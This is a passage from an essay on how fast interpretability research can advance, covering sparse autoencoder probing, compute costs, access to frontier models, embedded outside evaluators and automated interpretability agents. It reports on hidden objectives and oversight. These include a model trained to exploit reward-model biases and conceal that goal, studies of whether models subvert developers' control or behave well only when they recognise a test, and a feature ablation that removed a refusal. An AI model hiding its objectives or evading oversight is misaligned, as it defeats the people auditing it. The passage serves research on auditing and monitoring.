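On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe that used only one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where it was expected to do well. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

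The SAEs caused part of the trouble by losing relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

One test on one concept can't settle whether SAEs are useful, and Smith and colleagues later became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have won it, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 113 datasets, on subjects ranging from front-page headlines to basketball players. It examined whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already has several ordinary kinds of probe. With plenty of data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the datasets, and average accuracy would have fallen slightly. SAE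 probes also brought no consistent benefit when the data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and repeatedly mistook promising results for real advantages. Those advantages disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare with.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and their team made further SAE research a lower priority some months before its wider change of strategy. They still saw some use for SAEs, which had helped them find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so SAEs contributed to the ordinary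 probe's better result.

*Position* (2025) generalizes from such cases, arguing that the negative results mostly concern concepts the researcher chose in advance and that SAEs may be much better at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This is plausible, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their datasets without SAEs, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that their output is hard to interpret. New variants also continue to appear, such as the "turn-averaged" SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026.

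### Would a smaller field have learned this as fast?

About 17 months passed between Anthropic's first SAE paper and DeepMind's negative results. The two probing studies had 11 authors in total, including Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on both. The method that beat SAEs was a standard one that is much older. When Kantamneni and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. Most people working on SAEs were therefore doing something other than testing them this way, and far fewer researchers could have shown that the older method worked better.

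One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from around the time of the first SAE papers, suggested this kind of test. They asked for work that was immediately useful or that tested the field's central hopes, rather than work that scaled up mediocre results. A small field that followed this advice might have had an answer in 2024.

But the later tests were more convincing because of work others had done in the meantime. Kantamneni and colleagues used two large public collections of SAEs, which other teams had trained on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. If they had used the crude SAEs of 2023 and failed, readers could reasonably have blamed the SAEs. Smith and colleagues didn't think their own result was enough to justify changing direction. They were also persuaded by other teams' failures, including failed attempts to use SAEs to make a model forget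 dangerous knowledge and to steer its behaviour.

Having several teams test SAEs independently was much more useful than having so many people design new ones. Half as many researchers could probably have learned the same lesson as quickly, provided they included the people who ran the tests. But those people might not have been among them, because designing a variant with a better reconstruction score is a fairly safe project for someone who needs a result in a few months, while a practical test can easily end in disappointment, as these did.

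### Two communities with separate literatures

Some critics think newcomers to interpretability waste time on questions that others have already answered. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. NLP had a popular workshop on the subject in 2018 and a track at its main conference in 2020.

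Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models, to set the work apart from methods that highlight which pixels influenced a decision. Olah's former collaborators and others then moved on to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals. Many of the people who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they were worried about the risks of AI. Until mid-2023 the community shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many NLP researchers didn't know it existed.

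Popular tutorials often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could finish the recommended reading without coming across earlier work. One widely read guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The technique replaces part of a model's activity with activity from another input. In 2023 Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of the NLP workshop, complained that a prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant research, including better methods to compare with. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, also criticised the habit of reinventing older ideas.

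Neglecting this literature probably hindered later interpretability research. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that careless probing could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, and had begun to design controls for this. Korznikov and colleagues' test of SAEs with random parts is a similar control, but it came out in 2026, after years of work on new SAE designs.

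Still, the newer community did more than repeat old work. Saphra and Wiegreffe say research on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together. They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's popularity.

The two traditions are now much less separate. Naomi Saphra co-wrote the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers both and connects SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding. A newcomer who starts with it will get a much longer history than the 2022 tutorials provided.

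### When repetition is worth the effort

It can make sense for several teams to try a project that might fail. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66% with three independent attempts and 97% with ten. The second team adds 21 percentage points, but the tenth adds only about 1.

This argument depends on the attempts being independent. Most of the SAE variants relied on the same idea, that an SAE will find a model's real concepts if it reconstructs the model's activity accurately from a few features. If that idea is wrong, ten variants can all fail for the same reason. Ten teams with different ideas would be much less likely to all fail.

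Easy projects are also good training. Nanda guessed that a beginner with some preparation could solve the easiest problems on his list in a few days to two weeks. If ten people each spend two weeks on the same exercise, that adds up to about five months of one person's work, and the field gets ten people who have done a project from start to finish. A known answer also lets newcomers check their own work, which saves time for supervisors, who have little to spare. Repetition wastes much more time when newcomers spend several months on a problem without knowing that someone has already solved it.

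Repeating or re-examining earlier work can also reveal mistakes in results that the field relies on. In 2023, Wang and colleagues published one of the best-known circuits in a language model, for a task called indirect object identification. The model, GPT-2 small, gets text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" and should continue with "Anna". The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When researchers replace the output of the other heads with averages, the circuit keeps about 96% of the model's average preference for the right name.

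*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong. The circuit agreed with the model 99.5% of the time when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, the circuit made the same mistake only 15% of the time and otherwise picked the correct name. The model made 225 mistakes on one set of 26,000 test prompts, less than 1%, so they would hardly affect an average over all prompts.

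The circuit is real, but it leaves out much of what causes the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues searched for missing parts and added 63, each an attention head acting at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The 14% figure depends on how one disables the rest of the model. With two other methods, the original circuit reproduced 10% and 41% of the mistakes.

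This is a serious weakness if people want to use circuits to find out why a model went wrong, and having more researchers on the problem hadn't fixed it. Several teams had developed automatic ways to find circuits, but the ones Zhang and colleagues tested on this task had the same weakness. Their circuits reproduced between 11% and 42% of the mistakes under the main method. Giving mistakes more weight during the search helped, but made the circuit worse at reproducing correct answers.

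Induction heads may be another case of a sound result that explains less than people assume. Participants in the dialogue on the usefulness of the field thought that replacing such a head with a few lines of code that did only induction might recover just 10 to 20% of the performance the model loses without the head. If so, these heads do a good deal besides induction.

Replication can be difficult even when nobody has made a mistake. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude writes a rhyming poem, it chooses possible rhymes for the next line at the end of the current one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a search for the same behavior in open-weight models. The researchers reproduced the shape of Anthropic's graph of where in the text an intervention changes the rhyme, but they couldn't find the features for planned words that Anthropic had described. Anthropic's report didn't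 give the strength of its interventions or the probabilities without them, so the researchers had to work out suitable settings themselves.

They also found that two ways of searching for features led to different conclusions about whether the model was planning. Their result doesn't refute Anthropic's, because small models may not plan the way Claude does. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment on open models with more than 2.6 billion parameters, using either publicly available tools for extracting their features or a method that doesn't need such tools.

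## How far does progress depend on compute and access to models?

Even with a good question and a good supervisor, a new researcher needs a model to study and processors to run it on. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers while compute stayed fixed raised output by only a third. That example treated compute as a single input that all research needs, but interpretability projects differ enormously in how much they use. Some would run on a laptop, while others need tens of thousands of hours on expensive chips. A few need access to the internals of a model that a company has not released, which no university can buy.

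### What the experiments cost

Much of the field's best-known work uses tiny models. GPT-2 small, in which researchers found a circuit for choosing between two names, has 124 million parameters, which take up about a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each.

Running such a model also takes little compute. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 26,000 short prompts. If each prompt has about 20 tokens, one pass through the whole set takes about 130 trillion operations. An H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres, can do around 400 trillion a second in practice. Disabling each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn, and running all the prompts each time, would therefore take less than a minute of arithmetic. The actual run would take longer, because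 a model this small can't use the chip's full capacity, but a researcher would still spend far more time thinking about the results than waiting for them.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes more. The researcher has to run the model on billions of tokens and collect its activity at one location. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, and the smaller SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it saw about 4 billion tokens each. Running the model on that much text takes

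$$2 \times (2.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, and training the SAE itself adds less than a tenth. One H100 could do it in about 16 hours.

Transcoders can take much more compute to train. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a part of the model computes, which helps researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in another. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic uses, each feature can contribute to every later layer, so the transcoder may have many more parameters than the model it explains. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) estimated that training one on Gemma 2 2B would take 210 hours on an H100, and that a larger one on the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours.

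Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is on another scale. It contains more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues write in *Gemma Scope* that the project used over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. That is about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Google used its own chips, but the table converts everything to H100s and adds an illustrative price of $3 an hour:

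| Project | H100 hours | Price | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling every head in GPT-2 small | well under 1 | under $3 | minutes at most |
| One small SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 16 | $50 | 2 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B | 210 | $630 | 1 day |
| Cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | $11,500 | 20 days |
| All of Gemma Scope | 44,000 | $130,000 | 7.5 months |

Only the two transcoder figures are published estimates of hours. The others assume the chips run efficiently, which they often don't, and none of the figures includes the failed runs a less experienced team would have.

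For Gemma Scope, storage may have cost more than processor time. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk so that it could train many SAEs on the same recordings. Gemma 2 2B represents each token as 2,304 numbers at every layer, so 4 billion tokens produce about 18 terabytes at a single location, and the team recorded three locations per layer. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month. A group with less money can discard the activations and run the model again for each SAE, which saves storage but uses more compute.

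Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is even bigger and covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with both SAEs and transcoders. Google DeepMind says it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. Storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price. Gemma Scope 2 came out nine months after the company's interpretability team made SAE research a lower priority.

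### What a university group has

*$100K or 100 Days* (Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the computers they could use. Most could use between one and eight GPUs (the processors that run AI models) at a time, and only about 10% had access to H100s. The sample was small and self-selected, so it may not be typical, and some groups will have bought better machines since then.

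With eight A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia's data-centre chips, training would take about three times as long as the last column shows. A group could still train an SAE on a small model overnight, but the larger transcoder would occupy all eight chips for two months, and a copy of Gemma Scope would take almost two years. If four students sharing the chips each wanted to train that transcoder, the last one would wait eight months for a result.

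Khandelwal and colleagues were fairly optimistic about what academics could do with such machines. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. The researchers calculated that, with better settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, using less than half the total GPU time. Skill can therefore replace some compute, as the economists' models allow.

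Memory is a stricter limit than speed, because a model that doesn't fit in GPU memory can run only with cruder approximations or much slower methods. An A100 or H100 GPU usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B needs 54 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes and two GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 series, needs 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 on a machine with eight of these GPUs.

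### A hidden objective and four teams

Money can solve these problems, but outsiders can't buy the parameters of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic ran, which is the closest thing to an experiment on how much lacking the parameters matters.

The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. The researchers then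 trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had the model's parameters and training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, like an ordinary customer. The three teams with full access discovered the objective using SAEs, searches of the training data and cleverly designed prompts, but the fourth team did not discover it.

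We would expect this result if access matters, but it would also happen fairly often by chance. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, the team with the least access would have a one-in-four chance of being that team. The teams also differed in their members and methods, so the fourth team might have failed for other reasons.

A more serious problem is that the successful teams had both the model's parameters, which interpretability needs, and its training data. The data contained documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit. A team that found those documents had most of the answer, and all three successful teams made heavy use of the data. No team had only one of these two kinds of access, so the result can't show whether looking inside the model was necessary. A naturally occurring flaw might not leave such obvious evidence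 in the data, which would make the data less useful and the model's internals more useful.

A better version would have separate groups of teams with prompts only, with parameters, and with both parameters and data. If one kind of access raised the success rate from 25% to 75%, the experiment would need about 15 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large. Nobody has assembled 45 teams of human auditors. The materials are easier to get than they were, though. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues published an open copy of the game's model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire released SAEs for the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025, and they might work reasonably well on the altered one.

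### Models and tools that everyone can use

As the field grows, more researchers have to share the available GPUs, but they can all download the same published models and SAEs. Because one team trained and released the Gemma Scope SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues, among many others, could test SAEs on Gemma without training their own.

Barez and colleagues also make it easier to start, by publishing code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods in their survey. Newcomers can run and change a working experiment before designing one of their own.

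Published tools also influence what people study. Someone with three months and eight GPUs will naturally choose a model that already has good SAEs or transcoders, even if another model would suit the question better. The attempt to find Anthropic's rhyme-planning features in open models faced this constraint because it required tools that few larger models had.

The owner of an open-weight model publishes the finished parameters but often withholds the training data and intermediate versions, which researchers need to learn how a behaviour arose. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes all three for its Olmo models, and in September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them.

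Goodfire studied preference training, in which a developer shows the model pairs of responses and labels one of each pair as better. This had made Olmo 3 more capable, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to particular pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged the request. It then tried changing the data to restore the model's caution without making it less capable. Its method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

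Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, said the team "didn't have to guess" which part of the training had caused an effect, because it could change one part and compare the result with Ai2's official versions. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have found that Olmo complied too readily, but finding out why would have been much harder. The project shows that researchers can study even some questions about training runs without a company's permission, if someone has published a suitable run.

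The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to public models that are too large for most groups to run. David Bau's group at Northeastern University leads it, with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, specifying which activations to record or replace. Software sends these instructions to a server that already has the model in memory, and the server returns the results.

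Many researchers can share one copy of a large model, because most experiments take seconds and researchers spend most of their time doing other things. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. If 50 groups each kept their own copy, they would need at least 550 GPUs, most of which would be idle most of the time. Sharing works less well for training large transcoders, which keeps the GPUs busy for weeks.

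NDIF serves open models. In principle, a company could offer a similar service for a private model, since users can run experiments without downloading the parameters. But the company would have to limit what users could extract, and the service would let strangers see how its product works. This may be why the large companies have preferred to invite selected outsiders in.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

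Companies have given outsiders limited access for some time. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company let independent evaluators test early versions of GPT-5 for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour. Such testing mostly concerns what a model does rather than how it works.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a closer arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work with the company's internal systems. According to the details quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the visitors can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and can talk with the staff responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. This covers almost everything that outside interpretability researchers usually lack.

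Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment is interpretability. According to OpenAI, Goodfire will send researchers and use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

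Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. That seems fair, since an auditor normally reports mainly to someone other than the company it examines. But how fast the field advances depends less on whether Goodfire is independent than on how much it can publish. If it finds a better way to debug training and explains the method, the whole field benefits. If it can only report that the method worked on a model nobody else can examine, other researchers will have to take its word or try to reproduce the result on a model like Olmo.

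OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, reportedly declined the offer because it thought it could be more useful on its own. An acquisition would have given one of the field's largest teams permanent access to OpenAI's models, but probably much less freedom to publish or to work on anyone else's models.

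The other three placements show how access works in practice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months, or two person-years of work, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what its staff learn from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

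Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says the programme falls well short of this. She says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees in any real sense, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

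Interpretability researchers may need conversations with the staff who trained a model almost as much as they need its parameters. Suppose a Goodfire researcher finds that a feature for recognising tests appears suddenly halfway through a training run. An engineer who remembers that the team changed the data that week could explain it in five minutes. Without that engineer, the researcher might spend two weeks reconstructing the change from records.

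*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of AI development, so most of them will probably not work on interpretability. Anthropic's fellowship programme, through which Kola Ayonrinde improved the Jacobian lens, is a more direct route to interpretability research.

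All these arrangements have a limited number of places, because companies have to vet visitors, secure the systems they use and spare staff to answer their questions. If the number of outside researchers doubled, the number of places wouldn't double unless the companies chose to add more.

### The 6% that goes to safety

Researchers inside a company have to compete for compute too, with colleagues who are trying to build better models. Safety research received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company released in September 2026. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development done by AI itself.

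Anthropic calls these figures conservative. They exclude work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which check for harmful content. The company also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into safety.

That point holds for much of interpretability, but the 6% figure is weak evidence about interpretability in particular. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, so its share could be far below 6%. On the other hand, a project that uses interpretability to debug a training run may also help with capability, in which case the 6% might not include it. The figure also covers only one week, so a single large experiment could change it noticeably.

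The percentage can also mislead because it can rise without any extra safety experiments. If a company halved all its other research, the safety share would go from 6% to about 11%. The absolute amount matters more to a researcher. These figures don't include Anthropic's total, but if a company used 100,000 GPUs for research, 6% would be 6,000, or 750 times as many as a university group with eight. Staff there could be short of compute by the company's standards and still be able to train a set of SAEs the size of Gemma Scope in a few days.

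### Which questions need access?

Apollo Research holds that meaningful external testing requires evaluators inside the companies. Applied to interpretability, this view suggests that outside researchers are limited mainly by their lack of access. The best argument for this is that Anthropic's own staff did the interpretability work in the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling the number of researchers at METR would not have helped it look inside the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which it couldn't query.

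Yet researchers keep making important discoveries on models that anyone can download. They used such models to find the missing parts of the two-name circuit, reinterpret the car-and-cat neuron and test partly random SAEs. Outsiders could have done most of this work sooner, but no one had thought to check.

These examples concern different kinds of question, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Open models are usually enough to find out whether a method works, whether a published explanation is complete, or how a common mechanism such as an induction head operates. If a new kind of probe fails on Gemma, Llama and Qwen, there would be little reason to recommend it for Claude. Researchers can also plant flaws in open models for auditors to find.

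Researchers need access to a private model when their question is about that model in particular, such as why it attacked a computer system or whether it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. An open model may have the same fault for a different reason. Questions about the most capable models may require access only until an open model has the same abilities. For example, outsiders can't yet study Claude Mythos 5.2's skill at unwritten reasoning in open models, because none of them has it. But a company deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long.

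Monitoring needs work both outside and inside AI companies. A university group can develop a monitor on an open model and test whether it detects planted misbehaviour. But to find out whether it raises a false alarm in 1% or 0.01% of ordinary conversations, researchers need a sample of those conversations, which the companies have.

The limits on the next hundred people to join the field would therefore depend on what they chose to study. Those who studied circuits in small models could start the same week, and would run short of supervision or original questions before they ran short of compute. Those who wanted to train large transcoders would have to share a few machines unless someone paid for more. If all hundred wanted to examine an unreleased model, most of them, however talented, would have to work on an open model instead.

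## What can interpretability agents do on their own?

An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on another model's internals and reports an explanation. Like a new researcher, it needs processors and a model to study. But it can already use the standard tools, and anyone who can pay can run a hundred copies at once. Those copies could ease the shortage of experienced researchers or give those researchers more to check, depending on which parts of a project agents do well.

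In earlier automated interpretability work, people still chose the experiments. In the OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata started, a language model described neurons after reading texts that activated them, but researchers had set the procedure in advance. In 2024 Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that investigates neurons in image models. It generates or edits pictures, checks how a neuron responds, and uses the results to revise its hypothesis and choose the next experiment. Later agents for language models use versions of the same loop.

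### From a question to a description

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system called InterpAgent. In one example, a user asks it in plain English for features related to Spanish.

InterpAgent first looks for a feature worth explaining. For Spanish, it runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through Gemma 2 and records how strongly each feature of an SAE responds. It keeps the features that respond much more strongly to Spanish, after correcting for differences that would appear by chance among thousands of features. A language model then screens the candidates. In tests on several languages, between 0.2% and 4% survived.

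A second part of the system tries to explain the best candidate. It starts from a one-shot label, which a language model writes after reading the texts that most activate the feature. For the top Spanish feature, this label did not reflect the importance of the language. After several rounds of tests, InterpAgent settled on "Spanish verb forms expressing desire".

Another feature shows how the revision works. Its first label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. To test a label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the model. It then scores the label in seven ways, including how well a language model that sees only the label can pick out the texts that activate the feature. The agent looks at the weakest scores, works out what went wrong and writes a new label.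 The first label had left out that the texts were in informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French and ranked above the original.

The agent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stays the same and new texts reveal no more exceptions. If two quite different labels do about equally well, it reports both. The user also gets a record of every test.

InterpAgent can also check whether a feature affects behaviour. When a user asked for a feature related to explosives, the agent found one and subtracted it from the model's activity. The model stopped refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illegal one and followed harmless instructions. This is a proper causal test, though on very few prompts.

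Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 79% of 300 features when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the system, and for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original label competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would win 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good and chance decided the winner. With GPT-4o mini, revisions won only 64% of the time.

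Revision may still help, because the chance figure would be lower if the revisions were so similar that they tended to win or lose together. But the agent wrote its revisions to improve the same seven scores that then decided the winner. Comparing each original with only its final revision, on new tests, would be more convincing.

### One feature among 131,072

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human experts. They gave each agent a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and asked it to find the best-matching feature among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent could write its own texts and see which features responded, then had to submit one feature. Ten agents each attempted 20 concepts three times.

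The benchmark compares the submitted feature with one that experts chose, using three scores. Prominence measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the other features in the SAE, on a scale where the experts' choice scores 100. Selectivity measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from similar texts about something else. Steering measures how much more the model's output expresses the concept when the feature is added to the model's activations.

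| | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents come close to the experts on selectivity. A score of 92.9 means that the feature activates more strongly on a random text about the concept than on another random text about 96% of the time. On steering, the best agent gets only a little over half the experts' score.

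The design of the test explains some of this gap. Agents could measure how features responded to texts, but they couldn't try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the experts' features, including the one for cats, came from public steering presets. Human researchers under the same restrictions as the agents might also have done worse than the experts.

The agents also misread evidence they did have. In one attempt to find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote a sentence about going to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that had responded more strongly to the English version (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this response as negligible.

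The same agent could be careful on one task and careless on another. While looking for a cat feature, Opus 5 tested a candidate on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The candidate responded strongly to both, and more strongly to "copycat killer" than to a sentence about cats. Opus 5 correctly concluded that the candidate was detecting the letters c-a-t and rejected it.

Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. Kimi K3 came first although it tried an average of only 39 texts and 32 features per task, compared with 78 and 80 for Opus 5. General ability seems to matter more, as the agents' scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with an index of overall model performance, so we should expect newer models to do better. The ten agents didn't include Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

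### Explaining a circuit

Circuits are harder to explain than single features, because the explanation must cover how several parts work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 circuits in small artificial models. Engineers had built the models from short programs, so Khan and colleagues knew what each part did. For example, one model reads a row of letters and tracks the fraction so far that are x. One component marks each x, and another averages the marks.

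Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives a list of the circuit's components and a few example inputs and outputs. Taking one component at a time, it observes the component's activity and proposes what the component does. It then plans an intervention that could disprove the proposal, such as replacing the component's output with its output on a different input, and writes and runs the code. If the result contradicts the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three attempts in all. At the end, it sorts each component into one of five categories, describes it in words, and describes what the whole circuit computes.

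| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of its description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole circuit | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The first row somewhat overstates the agents' ability, because an agent that put every component into the most common category would be right 44% of the time.

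The agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. In a sample of 17 components, human raters judged that nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker tests. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as giving an array the wrong shape, so newer models and better software should prevent a lot of them.

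Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent that used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed sequence of steps. It described the whole circuit correctly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the model. These agents can evidently answer an interpretability question correctly without examining the model's internals.

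Success on small artificial circuits also poorly predicted performance on a larger, natural one. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters accepted eight of ten component descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, six from GPT-5.4, and only one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the artificial circuits best. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its activity was correlated with the answer.

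### When agreement with experts misleads

One way to test agents on natural models is to have them repeat published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this for six circuits, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent explained each component, then grouped components with similar functions. Another model compared the results with the published explanations.

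The agent seemed to do well, but so did a simpler system that made a single attempt from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component but gained no consistent advantage from them. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

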